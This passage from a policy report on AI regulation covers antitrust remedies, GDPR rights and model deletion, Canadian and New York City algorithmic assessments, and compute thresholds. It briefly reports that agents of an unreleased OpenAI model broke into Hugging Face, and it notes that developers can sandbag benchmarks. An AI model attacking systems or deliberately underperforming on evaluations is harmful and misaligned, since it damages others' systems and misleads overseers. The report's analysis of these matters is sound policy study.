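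Interoperability rules make it easier to change suppliers. The American precedent is the rule that lets people keep their phone number when they switch phone companies. For cloud computing, such rules might let Birch train a model at Northcloud and run it for customers elsewhere, which is difficult now because providers offer specialised tools and charge customers for moving data out. A common API would let an application switch from Northcloud's model to Birch's with little rewriting. Interoperability rules seem the least risky of the remedies, because they don't require anyone to decide on a fair price.

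Narechania and Sitaraman's other, more speculative interoperability idea is federated learning, in which several companies improve a shared model while each keeps its own data and sends back only what the model has learned from it. Regulators could require this so that no single company gets all the benefit of its users' data. But Northcloud, Alder and Birch each have their own model and would have to agree on a common one, which would remove much of the competition the rule is supposed to protect.

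In a companion policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the two professors add a tool that the article leaves out of its list: limits on who may enter the market, usually through licences. They give three traditional grounds for them:

- Licences protect safety, as with airline pilots and nuclear power plants.
- They prevent wasteful competition. American railways built rival lines at great expense, cut prices until they went bankrupt or merged, and left abandoned track behind.
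- They make universal service possible. Without them, newcomers serve the cheap customers in cities and neglect the expensive ones in the countryside.

For AI, this could mean checking certain models for danger or bias before release, which is close to what supporters of threshold tools want. Northcloud would have to verify its customers' identities, as banks do, and Birch might have to register its applications with the model or cloud provider they use so that officials could trace a dangerous one. Licences might also reduce duplicate spending on models.

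Licensing is an odd remedy for monopoly because it keeps competitors out. It makes sense mainly if the market will have only a few companies anyway and the government wants something in return for the licence, such as fair prices and a duty to serve everyone. The case for it therefore depends heavily on whether the market for frontier models is like that.

### Are frontier models a natural monopoly?

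An industry is a natural monopoly if one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the market for the most capable models tends strongly toward natural monopoly. Training a model costs an enormous amount once, while each additional answer costs very little. If training costs F, each answer costs c and a company gives q answers, the average cost of an answer is F/q + c, which falls as q grows.

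Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and each answer costs 0.1 cents. A company that gives a trillion answers has an average cost of 0.2 cents per answer. If two companies each train a model and split the market, the average rises to 0.3 cents. Vipra and Korinek add that leading developers benefit from moving first and from scarce chips, data and engineers. They expect much fiercer competition behind the frontier.

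Breaking a leading developer into competing halves would make both halves pay for training, which is a reason to regulate it instead. That reason doesn't apply to separating a developer from its cloud company, because training would still happen only once. Vipra and Korinek want antitrust authorities to stop leading developers from extending their power into neighbouring markets. They would also consider regulating these developers somewhat like utilities, with standards for price, safety, privacy and equal access. They see one possible advantage in concentration, since companies under less competitive pressure may spend more on safety research. But they warn that concentration could also lead to regulatory capture and leave much of the economy exposed to the same faulty model.

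Later evidence is mixed. OpenAI was the clear leader in mid-2023, but it has had competitors. SpaceX's Grok 4.5 launched at $2 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text) and $6 per million output tokens, against $5 and $30 for the strongest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. The lower price does not prove that Grok cost less to make, since launch prices may be below cost and OpenAI's smallest version was just as cheap. Still, a monopolist would not face this kind of price competition.

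Cursor also got around the cost of training by building its coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* reports that Cursor has since told two congressional committees it may phase out Chinese models, so this way into the market may narrow.

On the other hand, Cursor ended up inside a company that trains frontier models, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all sell coding agents. This is the spread into neighbouring markets that Vipra and Korinek feared. The frontier looks more like an oligopoly that is very expensive to join than the monopoly they also thought possible. That makes a weak case for setting model prices and a better one for rules on how suppliers treat customers who are also rivals.

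### Objections about investment and entry

In 2018, Andrea O'Sullivan and Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, argued that governments should mostly leave AI to "permissionless innovation", in which developers try new things without asking permission and the law deals with any harm afterwards.

The strongest argument for this view is about investment. Companies may build less if they have to share what they build. The Supreme Court raised this worry in 2004 when it refused to make a telephone company do more for its rivals. In AI, much of the money for new developers has come from cloud companies. The FTC's study covered about $24 billion of these investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which a strict separation rule would have forbidden. The cloud companies would have had fewer partners to favour, but there might also have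 been fewer frontier developers.

Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the current structure also discourages investment. They cite economists who have modelled "kill zones", markets where venture capitalists won't fund start-ups because a dominant platform would probably crush them. They also attribute the exceptional growth of internet applications to rules that kept them separate from internet transmission. This is a good precedent for coding tools and chatbots but weaker evidence about data centres, because much of the internet first ran on existing telephone lines, while cloud companies are still building the infrastructure for AI.

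Regulation can also make it harder for new companies to enter the market. Narechania and Sitaraman concede this, and accept that rules set in advance are worthwhile only where their benefits outweigh the harm from mistakes. The burden depends on whom a rule covers. Requiring only the largest cloud companies to offer equal access would give Birch better terms without any filings of its own, while requiring a licence for every model would make Birch pay for lawyers and tests before it earns anything.

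Separation has a similar problem. SpaceX recently became one of the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies, and it also develops Grok. A rule that covered every cloud company would make it give up one of these businesses, which would weaken a challenger to Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If the rule covered only those three, SpaceX could keep combining cloud, models and applications until it was large enough to pose the same problem they do.

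## Do data rights and algorithmic impact assessments work?

Unlike structural separation, data rights and algorithmic impact assessments are meant to help a job applicant rejected by a biased program. The rights should let the applicant find out what happened and challenge it, and the assessments should make organisations find the problem first. The evidence for both is weaker than their supporters hoped, although the best of it comes from a single, badly designed law in New York City.

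### Rights over personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to nearly every organisation that handles data about people in the EU. National authorities enforce it and can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Four of its rights matter most for AI:

- **Access.** People can get a copy of the data that an organisation holds about them. If a computer made an important decision about them, they can also get "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer who had failed an automated credit check for a phone contract. It held that the company had to explain in understandable terms how it had used the customer's data, and that a formula alone would not do.
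- **Deletion.** People can have their data erased if, for instance, the organisation no longer needs it or obtained it unlawfully.
- **Objection.** AI developers often train models on personal data without consent, on the ground that they have a "legitimate interest" in doing so. Anyone can object, and the company must then stop using that person's data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Meta offered Europeans an objection form before it began training on their public posts in May 2025.
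- **Automated decisions.** A computer alone may not make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, unless a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person has explicitly consented.

The last of these rights has a gap. An employer can have a recruiter approve the program's ranking with a click and then say that a human made the decision. The Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, when it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. Applicants still have to suspect that a program was involved, ask about it and complain.

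### Why a model cannot easily forget

A trained model, unlike a database, has no record of a person that can simply be deleted. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose birth date ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block all answers about him.

Removing one person's data from a trained model is difficult because of how training works. After each batch of examples x, the training program changes the model's parameters from w to w − η·g(x, w). Here g is the gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error on x, and η is a small step size. One person's data therefore shifts billions of parameters by tiny amounts. Subtracting that shift later does not remove all of the data's influence, because the program calculated every later gradient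 from parameters that the data had already changed.

The only certain way to remove data from a trained model is to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do for each request. A developer can make this cheaper by splitting the training data into, say, 20 parts and training a smaller model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one. But each model has learned from much less data, so the combined system is usually worse. Other "unlearning" methods adjust the finished model until it stops producing the information. Researchers have often recovered the information with a little further training, so these methods may only hide it.

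In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It also said that an authority could order a developer to erase an unlawfully trained model.

### Orders to delete models

The FTC has already ordered several American companies to delete algorithms derived from illegally collected data. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the remedy to the agency's 2019 order requiring Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms that originated even partly from Facebook data it had collected illegally.

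The case that established the remedy for AI models involved Everalbum, whose app, Ever, stored people's photos. According to the FTC, the company turned on facial recognition by default for most users, combined millions of faces from their photos with public images to develop facial recognition technology, and sold some of that technology to businesses. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent, and any models it had developed with users' photos. It had 90 days to destroy the models. According to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*, Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception" and that the agency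 had let earlier offenders keep their algorithms.

WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to a similar order in March 2022. Its Kurbo weight-loss app had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission. The FTC alleged that hundreds of children who had signed up as over 13 later changed their birth dates to show they were under 13, but kept their access. WW had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million.

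The FTC's December 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was mainly about how the company had used a model. Between 2012 and 2020 Rite Aid ran facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC said the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees followed, searched and publicly accused innocent customers. False matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or monitored its errors afterwards. The company agreed to stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same.

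These orders avoid the unlearning problem by destroying the whole model, and they take away the profit from breaking the law. But all three companies settled, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that fought it. None of the cases involved a large general-purpose model. Deleting a frontier model because of a small part of its training data would destroy a very expensive product that millions of people use. That penalty is probably too severe for a regulator to threaten credibly, and a regulator without a milder option may do nothing.

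The FTC has also become less willing to order companies to delete data and algorithms. In March 2026 one of its commissioners, Mark Meador, said that people see such orders as "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out. On the same day the agency announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required no deletion, as Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy also required none.

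In 2014, OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, without telling the users. Clarifai certified in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and said it had also deleted the models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes that Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models. Deletion twelve years later does little to help the people in the photos, and any models that others derived from Clarifai's may still exist.

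### Canada's assessment, step by step

An impact assessment should catch failures like Rite Aid's, since someone would have had to ask about accuracy before the cameras were turned on. Canada has one of the most developed versions, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Federal departments must complete it for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, such as a decision on benefits. The rule does not apply to private companies.

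The assessment is an online questionnaire, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains the scoring. A department first answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about the data are worth up to 55 of those points, questions about the effects on people up to 52, and questions about the type of decision only 8. The department then answers 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, about how it has consulted people and reduced the risks.

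Suppose a department wants software to help decide benefit claims, and its answers to the impact assessment add up to 90 risk points. That is 53% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III, or "high impact". (Level I runs up to 25%, Level II to 50%, Level III to 75% and Level IV to 100%.) If the department also earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, or 62 of 77, it may take 15% off its risk score. This lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%, and moves the system to Level II. With 61 points, the department gets no reduction and the system stays at Level III.

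The difference matters because the level determines the department's duties. Higher levels require stricter peer review and more human involvement, and at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. At every level, the department must consult its lawyers, test the system, monitor the results and give people a way to challenge a decision. The department completes the questionnaire early in design and again before launch, publishes the final version, and updates it on a schedule or when the system changes.

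Publishing every assessment is a strength because outsiders can read the answers and dispute them, which is more than most AI laws allow. But the scoring has a serious flaw. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option, so one that has never checked whether its system treats disabled claimants badly can get a lower risk level than one that has checked and found a problem.

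Answers in completed assessments also easily become routine. One department planning to use machine learning to sort a backlog of employment insurance cases had to describe how it would confine the system to clients' needs. Its answer, in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, begins by saying that strict adherence to the Treasury Board's guidelines is crucial, which is true of every such system. Critics had complained early on that a questionnaire was a weak way to evaluate a system and that the score left room for interpretation. At that time departments had reportedly submitted only one assessment, the Treasury Board's own, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*.

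### Europe, Colorado and California

The EU's AI Act requires some users of high-risk AI systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may affect, what could go wrong, who will oversee it and what they will do if harm occurs, then notify a regulator of the results. Unlike Canada's assessment, the EU's does not produce a score that determines further duties. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. It generally does not cover private employers that use AI to screen job applicants, although the GDPR already requires a data protection assessment for many such uses.

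The rights assessment was due to become compulsory in August 2026, along with most other duties for high-risk systems. Weeks before that date, the EU postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Nobody has had to do the assessment yet, so how well it works is still unknown.

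Colorado repealed its assessment rule before it applied. The state's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. After two years of attempts to amend the act, the legislature replaced it in May 2026. The replacement drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026) says it replaces impact assessments with notices, explanations after a bad outcome, a right to correct data and meaningful human review. The new law covers software that processes personal data and materially influences an important decision, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and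 Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), and federal law could displace it.

California has kept assessments under rules its privacy regulator completed in September 2025. Businesses must assess the risks of activities such as selling personal data or using software in place of human judgment for important decisions. They have until the end of 2027 to assess what they were already doing when the rules took effect in January 2026. From January 2027 they must also tell people about these automated decisions and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The assessments go to the regulator only on request, so the public will see much less than it does in Canada.

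### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has the longest record with compulsory checks on private companies. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required annual independent audits of software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion. Employers must publish the results and tell applicants that the software is in use.

Auditors measure bias with an "impact ratio". If a program selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 21/30, or 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The city does not require any particular ratio. It expected applicants to avoid employers with bad results, and employers to choose fairer software to keep those applicants.

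For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers trained 155 Cornell students to look for the audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that came only after someone applied. After checking the students' work and asking the employers for corrections, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

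The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer is covered only if it relies entirely on the software's output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could buy the same program and only one might need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and outsiders cannot check. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for a law under which nobody can tell compliance from evasion. Their sample was also narrow, consisting mostly of employers that recruit Cornell graduates.

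The results employers published look suspiciously good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports below 0.8. Yet in *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. This is hearsay from people who sell audits, but employers had a motive to withhold bad results. A low ratio on a public website could help a rejected applicant sue, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day. Published audits were still scarce a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every one they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits.

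In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office reported on New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law. Enforcement depended on complaints, so the state's auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the responsible agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

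Even that comparison makes the city's enforcement look better than it was, because researchers and campaigners had already identified the 32 companies as having published something. The agency had not investigated the far larger number that had published nothing. The *Null Compliance* researchers believed that the agency had no power to investigate without a complaint. The state's auditors concluded that it had this power but rarely used it, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

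The agency answered that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations on its own initiative, or to fully investigate the ones the auditors had found. An agency that relies on complaints will see little evidence of violations if people cannot tell that they have grounds to complain.

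### Is it all paperwork?

Some of the sharpest critics of assessments are on the same side as their supporters, including the AI Now Institute, which distrusts third-party audits. They worry that a company decides whether the rule applies, fills in the form or pays someone to do it, and then uses the result as proof that its product is safe. New York's experience supports much of this concern. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers also lease their software, so neither they nor their auditors can usually examine how the vendor built it.

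Supporters can reply that New York tested a weak version. A stronger law could require every employer to declare whether it uses such software, and the city could publish the declarations and audits in one place, which would end most of the uncertainty over who is covered. The law could also set a minimum ratio, or require employers to explain and fix a low one, so that a low ratio has consequences.

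There is also a known remedy for the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their own auditors. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) studied factories that had to hire their own pollution auditors. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The remedy may work only partly for AI audits, because experts disagree about how to measure bias in hiring, whereas a pollution reading has one correct value.

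Another argument for assessments is that they create evidence. The FTC's case against Rite Aid relied partly on the company's failure to carry out tests, and a compulsory assessment would show a regulator or a court what a company knew and when. But companies can foresee this too. New York's employers seem to have had more to fear from publishing a bad audit than from hiding it. To get honest assessments, a law has to reverse that incentive, with heavier fines for not publishing or some legal protection for companies that publish a problem and fix it.

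The New York results also raise doubts about Colorado's new approach. Trained students with half an hour to search usually failed to find the notices on company websites. Colorado's explanations should work better because companies must send them to each person they turn down, but that person must still recognise an unfair reason and have time to contest it.

None of this evidence shows whether assessments reduce discrimination. *Null Compliance* reports that New York's law made it impossible to know whether bias in hiring had gone up or down. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. It might have been useful to plan that study before the audits began.

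### Harms without a complainant

Data rights belong to a person who can point to data or a decision, and some harms leave no one able to do that. A program that decides who sees a job advertisement may never show it to older people, who then have no rejection to challenge. Statistics can reveal a pattern that no individual could see, but only for groups large enough to measure. New York lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Employers in the Cornell-led study omitted a fifth of the impact ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

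The people whom a dangerous model might kill are even harder to identify in advance. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, its training data may not include any data about the victims, so they would have nothing to access, delete or object to before they are harmed.

Impact assessments can be done before harm occurs, as Canada's is, but they start from a particular use. The Canadian questionnaire can't be completed without a decision, a client and a department. A developer that has just trained a general-purpose model may have none of these, and the model can be dangerous before anyone uses it for a decision. For example, OpenAI had not yet released the model whose agents broke into Hugging Face. A privacy regulator could have checked that every file in its training data was lawful without learning that the model could do this.

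## How do compute thresholds work, and what do they miss?

A rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. A compute threshold can apply earlier, because a developer can estimate before a training run starts how many operations it will take. But the number of operations is only a rough sign of what the model will be able to do.

### Counting the operations

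Training compute C is the number of chips N, times the operations each chip can perform per second H, times the share of that speed the chips reach in practice U (their utilisation), times the length of the run in seconds L:

C = N × H × U × L

Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 35% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The total is about 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than five times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over half the usual American threshold of 10²⁶. The developer would pass the EU threshold on the 17th day. To reach the American threshold, it would have to run the same chips for about 165 days, or about 37,000 chips for 90 days.

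Another method estimates training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training text, without using hardware data. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Austria's regulator RTR arrived at the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *Neu*. This puts the model above the European threshold and below the American one.

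The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method and allow an error of 30%. In the example, the true figure could be from 3.8 to 7.1 × 10²⁵, still between the two thresholds. Deciding what to count is harder. Under the guidelines, a developer must count the computing it uses to generate private training data with another model, including computing spent on samples it discards. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments.

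Outsiders have few ways to check a model's compute total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all the regimes it reviewed rely on developers' self-reported figures. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, suggests requiring developers to report both estimates and investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute.

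### Why lawmakers chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of compute thresholds. Researchers have found "scaling laws": a model's prediction errors fall fairly steadily as its training compute grows, and models that predict better tend to do better at other tasks too. A developer that cuts its compute to escape a rule will usually end up with a weaker model, whereas it could deliberately do badly on a benchmark without weakening its model.

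Compute is also convenient for regulators. Companies plan large training runs carefully because they are expensive, and a cloud provider can check how much computing a customer used without seeing its data or designs. A few companies own most of the world's AI chips, so regulators have fewer places to look. Training costs also rise with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at an optimistic rental price, the final training run costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶. A high threshold therefore leaves out most small developers.

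Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute predicts a model's errors, errors predict its capabilities, and capabilities predict its risk, but each prediction is imprecise. A threshold can therefore cover a very large model that is harmless and miss a small one trained on biological data that is dangerous. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 addressed the second problem by setting a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

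Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ training operations. The EU's figure probably reflected the most advanced models of the time. Supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, mostly defended 10²⁶ as a rough way to cover the generation after GPT-4.

For these reasons Heim and Koessler would use compute only to decide which models deserve a closer look. The developer would then test those models against capability thresholds, and the results would determine the safeguards. Records show early on whether a training run used more than 10²⁶ operations, but experts need a trained model and weeks or months of work to judge whether it can help a novice make a pathogen. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats the two kinds of threshold as tools with different functions that cannot replace each other. The EU similarly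 requires social media platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks, although having users is not itself a danger.

Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose compute thresholds, but in their Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they give a good reason not to base legal duties directly on dangerous capabilities. If duties began only when a developer discovered that its model was dangerous, the developer would have an incentive not to test for dangers.

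### Where the laws draw the line

| Law | Compute line | Money test for the main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Takes effect in January 2027 |
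| Federal FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, both over 36 months | Bill in the House, under revision |

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, but it creates only a presumption that a model is among the most advanced. A developer can argue to the Commission that its model is not, but it bears the burden of proof and cannot rely on its safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

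The American rules resemble one another more closely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, largely copied the state laws' definitions, including the 10²⁶ compute threshold. ArcaMax reports that the draft would have applied its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 appears to take the same approach.

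The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, applies its strictest tier to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months. Scott Franklin, a Republican supporter, said in a statement from Obernolte's office that the spending test leaves smaller innovators free to build. The bill combines the figures for affiliated companies, so a developer could not avoid the thresholds by splitting into several firms.

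A low revenue test combined with a high spending test should cover a heavily funded laboratory sooner than a $500 million revenue test would, but a developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests. A laboratory that raised $5 billion, trained a model with 10²⁷ operations and sold nothing would fall outside the main duties of the FRONTIER Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, however capable its model was. The EU has no revenue or spending test and would presume that the model posed a systemic risk if the laboratory offered it in Europe.

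Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the FRONTIER Act was being rewritten to leave stronger state laws in force, and that the new text was not yet public.

The number of models these laws cover is uncertain because the leading developers rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimated by mid-2025 that more than 30 models had passed 10²⁵. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass that threshold in the following months. There is no reliable count of models above 10²⁶, but there must be fewer of them, and they probably come from a handful of companies.

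### When algorithms improve

The capability developers can reach below a fixed compute threshold rises over time, because they keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁶/gᵗ after t years, so it takes 10²⁵ after log 10 / log g years. That is about 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year, or about 1.3 years if it improves sixfold each year.

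Chips also get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years for AI chips. Together with a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, this would cut the cost of reaching a given capability to about a quarter each year. A model that cost $70 million to train would cost about $1 million three years later. A company that could not have afforded the original might then match it with a small fraction of the compute, and no American compute threshold would apply.

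This seems to call for lower thresholds, but the growth of the largest training runs is a reason to raise them. Training compute has increased roughly fourfold a year since 2010, or tenfold in less than two years. A fixed threshold covers more and more models, including old ones that regulators already understand, and each one takes up the time of a limited staff. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. They would aim to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and review the figure twice a year.

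These proposals reflect different aims. A government that wants to know what the newest models can do should raise the threshold as those models use more compute. One that fears a particular ability, such as help with a biological weapon, should lower it, because that ability is just as dangerous in a model trained with less compute. Society may also adapt, for instance by vaccinating people or using AI to find and fix software flaws, so that a once alarming ability becomes tolerable. That is a reason to raise the threshold, but only after the defences exist.

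Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator would have to review the compute thresholds at least every two years and take improvements in algorithms into account, but it could only raise the thresholds. If a model trained with 10²⁵ operations turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it. Biometric Update describes another federal bill, also with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, under which the energy secretary could propose a new definition but Congress would have to approve it.

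The EU has more flexibility because the Commission can change its threshold without a new law. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. By April 2026, the Commission had not committed to one.

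### Smaller models that do more

A developer can also make a small model more capable without waiting for better algorithms. One way is distillation, which came up in OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX. Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, then uses another 5 × 10²⁴ to generate answers from it and train a small model on them. The small model may have much of the large one's skill, yet it is below every threshold in the table.

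The Commission's guidelines do not count the original model's training compute when a company trains a model on a competitor's answers. A practical reason is that the company usually doesn't know how much compute the competitor used. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model doesn't mention distillation.

Another way is to modify an existing model. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count fine-tuning and similar later training towards the 10²⁶ total, and the EU counts it too. Heim and Koessler thought counting it was impractical, because developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and unnecessary, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. That share has since grown. According to Erben and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run.

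Compute thresholds are harder to apply to a company that modifies someone else's open-weight model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. In the EU, the company takes on the legal duties of a model's provider only if its changes use more than a third of the original's training compute, or 2 × 10²⁵ operations for a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵. Yet research that Heim and Koessler cite found that improvements after the main training run can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. A company could therefore make a model much more capable while staying far below the one-third threshold, and so avoid a provider's duties. The Commission's choice is still understandable, because a lower threshold would cover thousands of harmless changes.

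Developers can also improve a model's results by using more computation when it runs. OpenAI showed this in September 2024 with o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding.

Repeated attempts can greatly raise a model's chance of success. If a model finds a working way into a computer system in 10% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 30 succeeds is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Real attempts are not fully independent, so the gain would be smaller. The gain also depends on being able to recognise a success. A hacker can try each method and see whether it works, while someone making a pathogen would need a laboratory to test each suggestion.

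*Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length and tries repeatedly. It notes that neither the EU's threshold nor Biden's attached any duty to computation at run time. Adding run-time computation to the training total would not work well, because a popular chatbot could exceed any threshold by answering enough questions.

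Another rule in Biden's order could have helped by requiring reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, with very fast connections between chips, whether their users were training models or running them. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example would reach only a fifth of that speed. Such reports would show a government who can do large-scale AI work but little about any particular model.

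### Regulating the developer by its spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. It would apply to everything that developer does with AI, including its small models and those it uses only internally.

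This rule would avoid arguments about counting, such as whether a developer must count computation twice if a run crashes and restarts, and when an updated model counts as a new one. It could also cover dangers that do not come from any one model, such as a spy stealing the design of a better algorithm, or hundreds of small models working together on a task that none could do alone. The Hugging Face attack, in which many agents cooperated, makes this last point more persuasive than it was when Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote.

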